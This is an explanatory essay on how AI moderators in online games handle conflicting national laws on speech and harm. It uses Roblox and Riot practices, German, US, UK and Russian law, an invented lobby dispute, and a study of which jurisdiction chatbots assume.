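# How AI moderators should act when jurisdictions disagree about what counts as harm

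## AI moderation in games with players from many countries

In an online game or virtual world, an AI moderator is an AI system that filters what players say or do, or decides complaints between them. It applies rules written by the operator, which is the company or community that runs the game and is responsible for the moderator. Large operators rely on AI moderators because people alone cannot keep up with the volume. In early 2025, Roblox, a platform where users build games and play each other's, carried 6.1 billion chat messages and 1.1 million hours of voice a day, in 28 languages. Roblox (2025) estimated that moderating the chat by hand would take hundreds of thousands of people working around the clock.

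PocketGamer.biz broke down Roblox's 123 million daily users in the second quarter of 2026 by region: 41 million in Asia-Pacific, 26 million in Europe, 22 million in the US and Canada, and 34 million elsewhere. Players meet in rooms, which are live spaces that several players share, such as a match, lobby, server or virtual venue. Each player lives in a jurisdiction, a country or state that has its own law and claims the power to apply it, and jurisdictions disagree about harm. The same sentence can be a crime in one player's country, protected speech in another's and not covered by any rule in a third, but the operator still has to tell its moderator how to handle it.

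### Filtering and adjudication

Moderation covers two jobs, filtering and adjudication. A filter checks each message as it is sent and has milliseconds to decide whether to stop it, usually with only one line of text and perhaps a few lines of context. Adjudication starts when someone complains, and a person or an AI system then decides whether a player broke a rule and what should follow. An adjudicator can read the whole conversation, look at the player's history and hear an appeal. Some of what matters in a dispute across borders, such as whom the speaker was addressing and who else was listening, is therefore information that an adjudicator can routinely find but a filter almost never can.

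Roblox can block typed text before anyone else sees it, but it cannot do the same with speech. Its voice classifier, a model that sorts speech into acceptable and unacceptable, works in eight languages and reaches a result within 15 seconds, by which time other players have heard the remark. The speaker gets a warning on screen and, after repeated violations, loses voice chat. Roblox puts the classifier's false-positive rate at 1%, but players talk for a million hours a day, so it still flags a lot of innocent speech.

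Adjudication often begins with a report from another player. In an older post, *VALORANT Systems Health Series*, Riot Games described reports as one of its two main ways of detecting abuse in its shooter VALORANT, and said it looked for repeat offenders rather than punishing everyone who was reported. Newer tools are designed to collect better evidence from the player making the report. Under the redesign in Roblox's *Safety Snapshot* (2026), a player can tap the offending avatar or object in a screenshot, and the tool attaches data that identifies the item for moderators. A case can also start without a report. According to Yang, Tullo and Rabbany's *Unified Game Moderation* (2025), the publisher Ubisoft runs a chat model that flags about 50 players per game per day for behaviour that merits a sanction.

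The mildest measure an operator can take against a player is to mask a word, so that other players see hash marks. The next steps are warnings and then time-outs from chat, which on Roblox used to stop at 30 minutes for small repeated violations and now run from five minutes to several days. Riot Games, which makes League of Legends and VALORANT, lists delays before a player may play again, the loss of a feature such as chat, fixed-term suspensions, permanent account suspensions, and finally hardware bans, which block the physical device so that a new account will not help. Operators don't have to apply these measures in order, and Riot can permanently suspend an account for a first offence if it was serious enough. In a transparency report filed in California, Roblox also lists reporting a user to the authorities where there is an imminent risk of harm.

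Penalties at the heavy end of that range can take away tournament places, streaming income and inventories that players spent years and a good deal of money building, according to Fenwick's *AI Moderation and Anti-Cheat Systems* (2026), a law firm's note on likely litigation. The German law firm Härting advises having a human employee review serious penalties such as permanent bans, because a player who wrongly loses paid-for content may sue for damages and to get the account back. Riot has people review appeals, and Roblox uses them for appeals, rare cases and complex investigations.

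### How Roblox filters text

Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* describes a text filter with three components. Much of what an operator can do about foreign law depends on systems like this.

The oldest component is a set of fixed rules, which staff can change quickly. When a news event prompts players to send a new kind of forbidden message, a new rule can block it within minutes, whereas training a model takes longer.

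The next models are specialised, each built for one type of violation, such as profanity or the sharing of personal information. Roblox trains them by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce a larger one's outputs with much less computation. The training data is a mix of real and simulated messages that Roblox keeps updating. It uses small models for their speed, because the text filters handle more than 750,000 requests per second. Small models are good at narrow tasks, such as catching listed words, but poor at handling terms whose use is still shifting.

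The newest component takes messages that a specialised model cannot confidently classify and passes them to a very large model that can take in more context. Roblox does not send every message there because very large models are too slow for live chat and, by its account, often produce more false positives. *Efficient Toxicity Detection in Gaming Chats* (2025) describes the same combination of rules, classifiers and human review across the industry, and also cites delay as the reason for sorting messages by the model's confidence. Roblox does not report what share of messages goes to the large models or how long a message waits there.

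The system sends a message to the large model to be judged in context only when it is unsure whether the message breaks Roblox's own Community Standards. A message that plainly complies with them goes straight through, whatever the law says where the reader lives. Roblox trains its models to miss as few violations as possible, even if they block some harmless messages, and then works to reduce the false alarms. To check its policies, it has several people label the same examples. If their labels agree less than 80% of the time, it takes the policy or the training to be confusing and revises it. This is a sensible test of whether moderators can apply a rule consistently, but it doesn't measure whether players in Saudi Arabia and the Netherlands would both accept the rule.

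Since 2026 the filter has rewritten some messages instead of masking them. If a player types "Hurry tf up!", the others may see "Hurry up!" with a notice that the system has rephrased it. So far this applies only to profanity in in-game chat, between age-checked users in similar age groups and people they have marked as trusted. The original message still counts as a violation, and a player who keeps swearing faces the same penalties as before.

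Roblox reports that in experiments in 2025, on-screen warnings and time-outs in text chat led to 5% fewer filtered messages and 6% fewer consequences from abuse reports. These effects are modest, and the experiments predate rephrasing, so they don't show whether it works. Filtered messages could have fallen because players became politer or because they learned to get round the filter, although the drop in consequences from reports makes the first explanation more likely. Roblox reports a larger effect for the three-part filter, which it says cut the prevalence of missed cases of someone sharing or asking for personal information, such as a phone number, by a factor of 20. It does not give the starting rate or a breakdown by language.

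A moderation system can perform well on average but badly in some languages. Al Shouk (2026), in *Roblox still lacks effective tools to moderate Arabic chat*, reported that the platform could detect up to 98% of attempts to share personal information in English chats but still lacked effective tools for Arabic. The Ubisoft model's performance also varied by language. Yang and colleagues scored it by macro F1, which combines the share of flagged lines that were actually abusive with the share of abusive lines the model caught, and gives rare and common categories of abuse equal weight. It scored 57 to 59% on German chat and 39 to 45% on Russian, against an English benchmark of 45%. The German lead probably doesn't mean much, since a single annotator checked 450 lines per game in each language. But the same message could well be blocked in one language and get through in another, even without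 any difference in law.

A player's language doesn't reliably indicate which country's law applies to them. English made up 80% of the chat in the two Ubisoft games, so presumably many players who live under German, French or Russian law were typing in English.

### House rules, and two kinds of law

Most of the rules a moderator enforces come from the game's operator, not from law. *Trust, Play, and Platforms* (Bradshaw and Jackson, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which terms of service work as a contract and a code of conduct puts that contract into plainer language. An operator can forbid things that no legislature has forbidden, and can change its rules when it likes. For example, Riot Games announced in a */dev* post on abusive chat that, starting with patch 26.5 of League of Legends, hate speech and threats would bring a ban from playing, where before they brought only a ban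 from chatting. Riot explained that players found it wrong to see someone who had said awful things queue for another game straight away. The same rule applies to players in California and Germany.

Laws apply even if the operator's terms don't include them, and some apply to the speaker. Under Germany's Criminal Code, for example, a person who uses Nazi slogans in public can be prosecuted. In the United States, the First Amendment keeps the government from punishing most speech of that kind, but it doesn't stop a private operator from banning it.

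Other laws bind the platform itself. In April 2026 a Moscow court fined Roblox 8 million rubles, about €90,700, on two counts of "LGBT propaganda", according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russia fines Roblox 8 million rubles over ‘LGBT propaganda’* (2026). The Russian regulator, Roskomnadzor, had already blocked the platform in December 2025, citing "extremist" content, "LGBT propaganda" and adults approaching children in chat. The block ended in June 2026, after the digital ministry declared that the company had "fully complied with Russian legal requirements on user safety", according to Meduza's *Russia ends Roblox block* (2026). Players in Russia could use the games again, but not chat. Meduza's *Russian kids can play Roblox again* (2026) quotes a notice telling them that chat was not available in their region. Roblox has also switched off chat in the United Arab Emirates. Restricting a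 feature by the user's location is a form of geo-blocking.

A single statute can bind both speaker and platform, but an operator has to treat their legal obligations separately. If it bans a player for a slogan, it is enforcing its own contract, and whether the player committed a crime remains a matter for a prosecutor. A country may fine the operator for leaving up a remark, even if the remark was lawful for the player who made it and that player has never been there. Over time, the law also shapes operators' own rules and even their models. Yang and colleagues note that the categories of abuse within one organisation shift "as business rules and legislation change", and an update at Ubisoft split the single category of threats into life-threatening and other threats.

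### Why a live room is harder than a feed

Social media companies have dealt with clashing laws for years, but games can't simply borrow their methods. Bradshaw and Jackson point to what they call synchronicity, meaning whether people experience a violation at the same moment or separately over time. A post on a social network gathers its audience over hours or days, so a platform that removes it after ten minutes spares most of the people who would have seen it. In a match, one disruptive player can spoil the game for dozens of others at once. Removing the words afterwards achieves very little, and the moderator still has to decide what to do about the player. Bradshaw and Jackson suggest that this may be why game companies tend to act against accounts while social networks act against content. Their evidence, a comparison of Microsoft's transparency report with Meta's, is thin, but the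 explanation seems right.

Social media feeds already differ from person to person, so people rarely notice when a post appears in one country and not in another. But players in a match share one conversation. If a moderator hides a remark from one player, that player hears the others laugh at or answer something he missed. Matchmaking also puts strangers from several countries together for twenty minutes, and each of them hears remarks meant for someone else.

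Riot Games notes in its code of conduct that players come from different cultures and that "not every joke or comment lands the same way". It advises players whom several others keep reporting to tone it down. That is reasonable advice for trash talk. But reports measure how many people took offence, and when players come from many countries, one of them can offend several strangers by saying something ordinary about his own life.

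### An invented case

The following case is invented. Twelve adults, all using English, are waiting for a match to start in a lobby with voice and text chat. A player in California, who lost the previous round to a player in Germany, taunts him over voice chat with a Nazi slogan. All twelve hear it. The player in Germany types back, "My husband shoots better than you, and he has never held a controller." The text filter finds no profanity or personal information in the message and delivers it to the whole lobby, including a player in Russia who has taken no part in the exchange.

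Two complaints arrive within a few minutes. The player in Germany reports the Californian for hate speech, says the slogan is a crime where he lives, and asks the operator to remove the Californian from the game. The player in Russia reports the player in Germany for mentioning a husband, calls this "LGBT propaganda" that Russian law forbids, and says the operator has to delete the message and punish its author. (On Roblox, as of June 2026, the player in Russia would have had no chat to read.) The Californian has not filed a complaint. The operator has the text of the reply, the country on each account and, if it records voice, a few seconds of audio.

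## Work out which laws apply and whether they conflict

Both complainants from the lobby assume that the law where they live governs the remark. An operator that accepts this can enforce a law that does not apply to the speaker. It first has to find out which countries' laws apply to the remark, and then check whether obeying one of them would mean breaking another.

### Connecting factors

A connecting factor is a fact that ties a dispute to a jurisdiction, such as where the speaker or the target lives. Courts once used a single factor, usually the place where the act occurred, to choose the one law that governed a dispute. *Against Cyberanarchy* (Goldsmith, 1998) describes how that approach broke down during the twentieth century. Today a country can regulate acts that happen on its territory, acts that have significant effects there, and acts by its own citizens or residents. Several countries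 can therefore apply their laws to the same remark.

For some offences, whether a law applies depends on where the speaker was when they posted. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) reviewed the conviction of a man who had put swastikas on an internet platform he had set up. At the time, section 86a of the German Criminal Code punished the public use of such symbols only inside Germany. The court acquitted him on that count because he had acted in the Czech Republic. According to *Volksverhetzende Inhalte im Internet* (Schiemann, 2018), the ruling led the chamber that represents the German states to propose a law against "propaganda tourism", meaning going abroad to post what would be illegal to post at home. The first bill lapsed and a second followed. According to *Das strafbare Verwenden von Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger und terroristischer Organisationen* (Trips-Hebert,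 2021), a paper from the German parliament's research service, an Act of November 2020 then extended section 86a and three related offences to acts abroad.

Under section 5 of the code, the extension covers a symbol used abroad only if people in Germany can perceive it and the user is a German citizen or has the basis of his livelihood in Germany. So the player who reported the Californian in the lobby is right that German law bans the slogan, but the Californian probably committed no crime under section 86a unless he is German.

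Other offences depend on where the audience is. In December 2000 the same court, in the judgment reported as *Verbreitung der Auschwitzlüge im Internet* (2001), held that German law applied to Holocaust denial that an Australian citizen had posted on a foreign server accessible in Germany, if the statements were apt to disturb the peace in Germany. Another panel of the court rejected that reading in 2016, in a case about a speech in Switzerland, and the 2020 Act then covered some of the same conduct. An operator has to look up the particular offence, and look again when courts or legislatures change it, because German law as a whole doesn't consistently follow either the speaker or the audience.

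Citizenship can also affect which laws apply. Hefendehl explains in *Vorlesung Strafrecht Allgemeiner Teil* (2023) that German criminal law generally applies to what Germans do abroad if the act is also punishable where they did it. Operators rarely know a player's citizenship, and it would be odd to collect it just to moderate chat.

Where the operator is based and which markets it targets determine which countries can make it obey. Goldsmith distinguishes a country's power to write a rule from its power to enforce one. He says a country can generally enforce its law only against people who are present or hold assets there, people against whom foreign courts will enforce its judgments, and people it can extradite. Extradition treaties usually require that the act be a crime in both countries, so California would not hand over a player for a slogan that is lawful there. An operator is much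 easier to reach because it may have staff, servers or revenue in many countries. A country where it has none of these can still block it, as Russia blocked Roblox.

Some laws now apply to a platform because of the market it serves. The EU's Digital Services Act covers platforms that offer services to people in the EU, wherever the company is based, if they have a significant number of users there or target a member state. A company that prices its game's currency in euros and runs servers in Frankfurt would have trouble arguing that it doesn't target the EU. The UK's Online Safety Act uses a similar test. According to Goldsmith, American courts deciding whether they can hear a case against an out-of-state defendant have mostly required more than a website that people in the state can open, and look for signs that the defendant targeted the state.

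### What a choice-of-law clause can settle

Terms of service usually name a governing law, but that choice can displace only what Goldsmith calls default laws, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. The operator still has to check for mandatory laws, which apply whatever the parties agree, generally because they protect one of them or someone outside the contract.

A clause choosing California law can settle which law a court uses to interpret the code of conduct, or to decide whether a ban breached the contract. Goldsmith adds that in many circumstances the clause can also cover torts (civil wrongs such as defamation) that arise out of the parties' relationship. The contract can also work as private law. He mentions chat rooms that admit only people who consent to the community's norms. Nearly every online game works this way today.

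Criminal law is mandatory, so a choice-of-law clause can't make a banned slogan lawful in Germany or protect an operator from a fine in Moscow. A clause also can't bind people who never agreed to it, such as someone whom players defame in a room he has never entered. Mandatory law also restricts who can consent, which matters in games with many children. In the EU, the Rome I Regulation prevents a company that directs its business at a consumer's country from using a clause to remove the mandatory protections of that country's law. In a 2016 case against Amazon, the EU's Court of Justice held that a clause is unfair if it leads consumers to think only the company's chosen law applies.

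Players agree to the terms with the operator and usually not with each other. If the German player sued the Californian for insulting him, the clause might have no bearing on the case.

### Do online spaces need their own law?

Johnson and Post (1996) argued in *Law And Borders* that the internet had cut the link between territory and law. A government couldn't control messages that crossed its border undetected, and a user couldn't tell from her location whose rules applied. A website affected the country that hosted it no more than any other. If Minnesota could regulate gambling on a foreign site because its residents could open the page, they argued, then Singapore, Iraq and every other country could regulate it at the same time.

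Johnson and Post suggested treating cyberspace as a separate place, with a border made of screens and passwords. The operators and users of each area would make its rules, and governments should defer to those rules as long as they did not fundamentally harm the vital interests of people who never went there. They borrowed this idea of deference from comity, the practice of one country's courts respecting another's laws and decisions. Areas could have different rules, and people who disliked the rules in one could leave for another.

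Goldsmith replied that nothing about this was special. People online, like people on the telephone, are in real places and affect others in real places, and ordinary law already handles acts that several countries claim the power to regulate. He thought Johnson and Post exaggerated the danger of universal liability, since few countries could enforce their rules against any given user. He also expected technology to restore borders. When Bavarian prosecutors threatened the online service CompuServe in 1995 over discussion groups that broke German pornography law, the company cut off the groups for its customers worldwide because it had no way to block them in Germany alone, and then began looking for one.

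Post (2002), in *Against “Against Cyberanarchy”*, answered that scale matters. He granted that selling one digital book to Singapore is no harder for the law than selling one on paper, but argued that a rule that works for a few cross-border transactions may fail when every transaction crosses borders. He imagined a map of every event that affects someone in Singapore. In 1450, nearly all the points would lie around the city. By 1950, more would lie elsewhere, but the map would still show where Singapore was. On a map of online events, the points would be scattered across the globe, so a principle that lets a country regulate whatever affects it would let every country regulate nearly everything.

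Events have mostly supported Goldsmith's view of who holds power. When he wrote, no country had yet punished anyone for posting something with unforeseen effects there. In April 1999, German police arrested the Australian Holocaust denier when he came to Germany, but he could easily have foreseen that the country would object. Operators can now separate users by country well enough to switch off chat in Russia and leave it on in neighboring countries. States have shown no inclination to defer to a game's self-government.

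Post's point about scale holds up better than the separate legal order he wanted. *Law in the Digital Era* (2012) reviewed the dispute through copyright, privacy and free expression, and concluded that scale matters and that old legal solutions need to be reconsidered. A court can spend a year deciding which law governs one insult, but Roblox can't do that for every chat message. It applies its own rules to nearly all of them, which is close to what Johnson and Post predicted, although the company, rather than its users, writes most of the rules. *Volume 11, Number 2* (2006) of the journal First Monday extended the argument to virtual worlds, with a new piece by Johnson and Post and one by James Grimmelmann on how real and virtual worlds depend on each other.

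Both positions are weaker when applied to games. Johnson and Post accepted that people need a voice in the rules where leaving is hard, but assumed that leaving online spaces would be easy. A player with years of purchases and friends in one game can't easily leave. Goldsmith relied on filtering by country, which works for a web page but much less well for twelve people talking in one room.

### Inferring where a player is

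Once the operator knows which connecting factors matter, it has to find the relevant facts. It usually infers them from data that players leave for other reasons, and each piece of data is evidence of something slightly different.

The most common evidence of a player's location is an IP address, the number that identifies a connection to the internet. Commercial databases match ranges of addresses to countries. The match is evidence of where the connection comes out, which is usually where the player is now, but it is weak evidence of where he lives. Johnson and Post warned in 1996 that anyone determined could reconfigure a connection to appear elsewhere, and today a virtual private network (VPN) does this for a few dollars a month. The match can also be wrong without any intent to deceive, as when a company routes its staff through a foreign office or a phone roams through its home network.

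The country on a player's account is either the one he gave when he signed up or the one the operator filled in from his IP address that day. It may be years out of date, and some players give a false country to get lower prices or an earlier release. If the player answered honestly, though, the account country is better evidence of residence than an IP address, and consumer law often depends on residence.

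A payment card shows which country's bank issued it, and that is harder to fake than a country entered in a form. But a student abroad may keep using a card from home, a child may use a parent's, and gift cards don't identify the buyer. Players who never pay leave no such evidence, and they can be the majority in a free game.

Connection delay can help check a player's location. A signal covers roughly 200 kilometres of optical fibre in a millisecond, so if a player's machine replies to a Frankfurt server within 20 milliseconds, it can't be more than about 2,000 kilometres away. A VPN can lengthen that delay but can't shorten it. A reply that fast therefore rules out California, but it doesn't show whether the player is in Germany or Poland.

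An operator does better to combine these signals than to trust any one, and to record how sure it is. Some errors are acceptable when a filter hides a message in one country, but if a permanent ban depends on the player having been in Germany, someone should check. During adjudication, the operator can ask the player, bearing in mind that he may know which answer suits him. Privacy law limits how much of this data an operator may gather.

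Language is the weakest signal of which laws apply, but an AI system is likely to rely on it because the text of a message is often all it has.

### Which country's law a model assumes

Wang and Suresh (2026), in *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, tested how language models respond when a prompt names no country. They wrote 60 short prompts about public rules and services, such as "Legal protections for freedom of expression" and "Platform accountability for online services", and removed every mention of a country, statute or agency. A bilingual researcher prepared each prompt in English and Chinese. They gave the prompts to seven models, four from American developers (Llama-3.1-8B, Claude-Haiku-4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash) and three from Chinese developers (Qwen3-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and DeepSeek-Chat).

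Each model answered every prompt under three conditions, giving 2,520 responses in total: with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. An annotator who couldn't see which model had written each response labelled the jurisdiction the response assumed, or marked it as comparing several, staying generic or failing to answer. A second person independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first 83% of the time.

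With no added instruction, many of the models were reasonably cautious when asked in English. The American models assumed US rules in 29% of answers and otherwise mostly compared countries or answered in general terms. The Chinese models compared several countries in 61% of answers. When asked in Chinese, the models were more likely to assume one country's rules. The American models assumed Chinese rules in 43% of answers, and the Chinese models did so in 62%. Telling the models to be helpful changed the form of some answers but not the overall pattern.

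The models showed little caution when they had to give one answer. Across all seven, 74.5% of responses to English prompts then assumed US rules, and 53.3% of responses to Chinese prompts assumed Chinese rules. Most of the other responses to Chinese prompts were generic, while the American models sometimes chose a third country in English (21%). Under all three conditions, every model was more likely to assume Chinese rules in Chinese and US rules in English. Wang and Suresh also subtracted the share of answers assuming Chinese rules for English prompts from the share for Chinese prompts. For the American models, this gap was 42.5 percentage points with no instruction and 57.9 when they had to choose. The uncertainty ranges are wide (17 to 65 points in the first case) because each estimate uses only four models, but both stay above zero.

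The audit covered only two languages, and its prompts were bare noun phrases, while a real complaint may contain clues about where people are. It can't separate the effect of language from differences in translation or from hidden instructions that a provider adds. Wang and Suresh asked models for legal and administrative information and never asked them to moderate a message, so the 74.5% figure doesn't measure how often a moderator would apply the wrong law.

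The risk still carries over, because an adjudicator must return one verdict, as the third condition required. Everyone in the invented lobby uses English, so if the operator sends the transcript to a model and asks whether the slogan is illegal, the model may well answer for the United States, although the complaint is about Germany. Wang and Suresh recommend that a system ask for the location or state which country its answer covers. Asking would take too long in a live filter, so the operator should determine the jurisdiction in ordinary software and pass it to the model as a field with the message, allowing "unknown" as a value. The model may still apply the named law incorrectly.

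### How four countries treat the same conduct

The table lists the main rules that apply to speakers. The British entries describe the law in England and Wales. "Protected" means protected from punishment by the government, not from an operator's own rules.

| Conduct | Germany | United States | United Kingdom | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremist symbols | Crime to use symbols of Nazi and certain banned organisations in public (Criminal Code, s. 86a) | Protected, unless part of a threat (*Virginia v. Black*, 2003) or incitement to imminent lawless action (*Brandenburg v. Ohio*, 1969) | No general ban on Nazi symbols; crime to display support for a banned terrorist group (Terrorism Act 2000, s. 13) | Offence to display Nazi or "extremist" symbols (Administrative Code, art. 20.3); crime if repeated (Criminal Code, art. 282.4) |
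| Insults | Crime, usually prosecuted only if the victim asks (s. 185) | Mostly protected; narrow exception for face-to-face "fighting words" (*Chaplinsky v. New Hampshire*, 1942) | No general offence, but "grossly offensive" messages on a public network are a crime (Communications Act 2003, s. 127) | Administrative offence (art. 5.61) |
| Threats | Crime to threaten serious offences, including bodily harm (s. 241) | Crime if a "true threat" and the speaker was at least reckless (*Counterman v. Colorado*, 2023) | Crime to send a threat of death or serious harm (Online Safety Act 2023, s. 181) | Crime to threaten death or grave injury if the victim has reason to fear it (Criminal Code, art. 119) |
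| Repeated harassment | Crime of stalking, including by electronic contact (s. 238) | Federal crime of stalking, including online (18 U.S.C. 2261A); state laws add more | Crime after at least two incidents (Protection from Harassment Act 1997) | No specific stalking offence as of 2025; single acts may break other laws |
| LGBT content | Lawful; hateful insults over sexual orientation can be a crime (s. 192a) | Protected | Lawful; crime to use threatening words to stir up hatred over sexual orientation (Public Order Act 1986) | Offence to spread "propaganda" to any audience (Administrative Code, art. 6.21); Supreme Court banned the "international LGBT movement" as extremist in 2023 |

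The four countries agree most about serious threats. An operator can write one strict rule on threats for everyone, provided it allows ordinary talk in a shooter game, where "I'm going to kill you" often just describes the play. The countries disagree most about symbols and LGBT content, the subjects of the two complaints.

A label such as "illegal in Germany" also leaves out most of what a German court would consider. An older version of section 86a, reprinted by the bpb, Germany's Federal Agency for Civic Education, provides for up to three years in prison or a fine, with exceptions for art, teaching and reporting, among others. *Kennzeichen verfassungswidriger Organisationen*, a paper by the German parliament's research service, adds that courts don't punish the use of a symbol in plain opposition to the group, such as a crossed-out swastika. Irony may not be plain enough. A filter that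 matches images of swastikas would treat neo-Nazi and anti-fascist posts the same way.

The BGH (2009) held that a Nazi organisation's slogan translated into another language is not a banned symbol under section 86a. All twelve players in the lobby were speaking English. If the Californian shouted the slogan in English, the complaint would fail under that section for a second reason. Other sections might still apply, and the operator's own rule against hate speech would cover the taunt in any language.

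On the other complaint, Russian law bans propaganda about same-sex relationships for any audience, but bans merely depicting them only for minors. Everyone in the lobby is an adult, so only the propaganda ban could apply. A Russian court would have to decide whether one remark about a husband's shooting counts as propaganda, and an operator with a business in Russia may not want to risk that case.

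### Whether these laws reach an avatar

In virtual reality (VR), a player sees through the eyes of an avatar that copies his head and hand movements, and much of the harm there involves no words. *Trust and Safety in Social XR* (Redeker, Pfannenschmidt and colleagues, 2026) examines the policies of VRChat and Meta's Horizon Worlds. It lists simulated groping, intrusive following and enactments of violence, and describes research in which people reacted to such events much as they would to a physical threat. It also cites four forms of sexual harassment that Ramirez and colleagues identified as specific to immersive spaces: taking control of another person's avatar to make it look sexual without consent; using faked likenesses, such as that of a victim's abuser; posing as a member of a marginalised group to harass that group; and design that leaves some users no acceptable body to choose.

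The law applies to the person behind the avatar if his conduct fits the wording of an offence, and displaying a banned symbol usually does. Germany's section 86a expressly includes uniforms and forms of greeting, and since January 2021 it has referred to "content" instead of "writings", a change the legislature made to cover digital communication. An avatar that gives a Hitler salute in an open room could therefore fall under it. *Strafgesetzbuch section 86a*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, recounts that an attorney general declined to treat one video game with Nazi imagery as illegal and called a 1998 ruling outdated. But permission for a developer to depict Nazis in a story doesn't necessarily cover a player who salutes strangers. Russia's ban on displaying symbols could plausibly reach an avatar that carries a rainbow flag, since its Supreme Court has classified the "LGBT movement" as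 extremist. In the United States both displays would normally be protected.

A gesture can be an insult under German law, and there is no obvious reason to exclude one made by an avatar. It is harder to say whether insulting a pseudonymous avatar counts as insulting the person behind it. Johnson and Post thought an online identity might deserve redress for damage to its reputation even if it doesn't correspond exactly to one real person, but ordinary law generally requires an identifiable victim. Threats are easier to classify. A spoken threat over the game's voice chat is a communication, whichever avatar appears to speak. A throat-cutting gesture would be more open to dispute, particularly in a fighting game.

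Laws against repeated harassment are the best fit for an avatar that keeps following someone. The British statute requires a course of conduct but not physical contact, the American one expressly covers online services, and the German one includes acts comparable to those it lists. Each has its own threshold, which one unpleasant encounter won't meet. The law covers groping less well. Sexual assault in Germany and England requires touching the victim, so a simulated grope, however distressing, probably doesn't qualify unless a court accepts that pressure from a haptic suit counts as touching. Redeker and colleagues note that the EU's data protection and platform rules aren't fully equipped for immersive spaces either. For a single simulated grope, the operator's code of conduct is usually the only rule that clearly applies.

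### A test for a conflict of duties

Once an operator knows which laws apply, it can check whether they conflict. It takes one act, specifies who would do it and who would see it, and marks it as forbidden, permitted or required under each law. If one law forbids the act and another permits it, the laws differ, but the operator can obey both by not doing it. If one law forbids the act and another requires it, the operator faces a conflict of duties and will break one of the laws whatever it does.

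The US Supreme Court drew the same line in *Hartford Fire* (1993). London reinsurers had refused to sell certain cover to American insurers, which was legal in England but, the claimants alleged, illegal under US competition law. The Court saw no true conflict, because English law didn't require the refusal and the reinsurers could have obeyed both laws. Four justices dissented on this point because they thought the Court should first have asked whether it was reasonable to apply American law to London. Their objection is fair, because the test can only show that obeying both laws is possible. A permission can reflect a serious policy, as the First Amendment does, and a company that always avoids whatever any country forbids will gradually apply every country's prohibitions to every player. CompuServe took this approach for a time.

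The laws on the message about the husband differ but don't conflict. Even if Russian law forbids showing it to the player in Russia, German law allows its author to write it but doesn't require the operator to deliver it to a stranger in Russia. The operator can obey both laws by hiding the message from that one player or by deleting it for everybody. The test doesn't determine which option is better.

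The complainant also demanded that the operator punish the author, which is a separate act and needs its own marks. Germany's General Equal Treatment Act forbids discrimination over sexual identity in mass consumer contracts, and banning a man for mentioning his husband might well violate it. Russian law may prohibit the message, but it does not require an operator to ban someone in Germany from its game. So the operator's duties don't conflict here either, although the complainant implied that they did.

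The laws would conflict if the man who used the slogan were a German citizen living in Texas and had typed it, in German, in a public text chat that the game stores. Section 86a would then apply to him. Under the Digital Services Act, an operator that learns of illegal content must promptly remove it or block access, or it can become liable itself. But a 2021 Texas law, HB 20, forbids large platforms to "censor" a user's expression because of its viewpoint. Its exception for unlawful speech covers only speech that is unlawful under American or Texas law, and the law overrides any choice-of-law clause that would waive its protection. The operator therefore could not leave the slogan up under German law but would have to under Texas law.

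This conflict is mostly theoretical, for reasons an operator should check individually. HB 20 covers only platforms that have more than 50 million monthly users in the US and whose primary purpose is posting messages or similar content, so a game in which chat is secondary may not qualify. The act may also be too broad. It applies to expression that people share or receive in Texas, so hiding the slogan only from viewers in Germany might satisfy both laws. However, the speaker could argue that this is still censorship, because the statute's definition includes denying "equal access or visibility".

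The law's validity is also in doubt. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (July 2024), the Supreme Court set aside the appeal rulings on HB 20 and a similar Florida law and sent both cases back to the lower courts. At that time, neither state could enforce its restrictions on removing posts. The majority thought Texas was unlikely to succeed in applying its law to the main feeds of Facebook and YouTube. It did not decide whether Texas could apply the law to other services, and live game chat is very different from a curated feed. An operator should check the status of the litigation when it needs the answer, and should not treat HB 20 as requiring it to carry the slogan unless the courts have allowed Texas to enforce the law.

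## Gather evidence under different privacy laws

Knowing which law covers the slogan in the lobby is of little use if nobody can establish what the Californian said. The German player's reply passed through the operator's server as text, but the slogan was only spoken. Few of the strangers who heard it will remember whether it was in German or English, a distinction that matters under section 86a.

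Riot Games said in its *VALORANT Voice Evaluation Update* that it wanted to record voice chat so that it would have clear evidence of a violation before it acted and could tell players why it had penalised them. A transcript is easier to store and search than audio, but speech recognition makes mistakes with shouting, slang and mixed languages, and written words don't show whether someone was mocking a slogan or meant it. An adjudicator should therefore be able to listen to the relevant audio before imposing a serious penalty. But a recording captures everyone who speaks, and each speaker may live under different rules about recording.

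### Who has to agree to a recording

US federal law allows recording a call if one party consents. *Telephone and electronic communications*, a state-by-state guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, shows that most states follow the same rule. About a dozen, including California, Florida, Illinois, Pennsylvania and Washington, generally require every party's consent. An operator is not a party to its players' conversation, so even under the one-party rule it normally needs at least one player's consent.

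These laws rarely require signed consent. Washington accepts a reasonably effective announcement to everyone in the conversation, and Massachusetts forbids only secret recordings. Text raises fewer problems. Pennsylvania's highest court has held that people who write in a chat know the other parties will have a record of it, and so consent to that record by taking part.

In *Kearney v. Salomon Smith Barney* (2006), California's highest court considered a case in which brokers in Atlanta had recorded calls with clients in California without telling them. Georgia law allowed this, but California law did not. The court applied California law after finding that not doing so would harm California's policy more than applying it would harm Georgia's. It reasoned that firms in Georgia could still record every call as long as they told Californians at the start. It refused damages for past recordings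 because the firm could reasonably have been unsure which law applied.

The court called this a "true conflict" because both states had an interest in applying their own law. It was only a difference in law under the test for a conflict of duties, because Georgia permitted secret recording but didn't require it. The firm pointed out that an industry rule requires some brokers to record their calls, but the court answered that even those brokers could tell their clients they were being recorded.

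Suppose ten adults share a voice room during a match, nine of them in Georgia and Texas and one in California. Georgia and Texas law allow recording if any one player consents. California law requires all ten to consent, so the Californian's consent alone is not enough. Leaving his voice out of the recording may not help, because a California appeal court held in 2020 that recording only one side of a conversation could still break the law.

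The operator could argue that the statute doesn't apply because it exempts conversations in which people could reasonably expect others to overhear or record them. That exemption fits a match among ten strangers fairly well, but not a private party of friends. California also has a separate provision for calls that involve a mobile phone, whether or not they are confidential, and it might apply to the room if a player joins from a phone.

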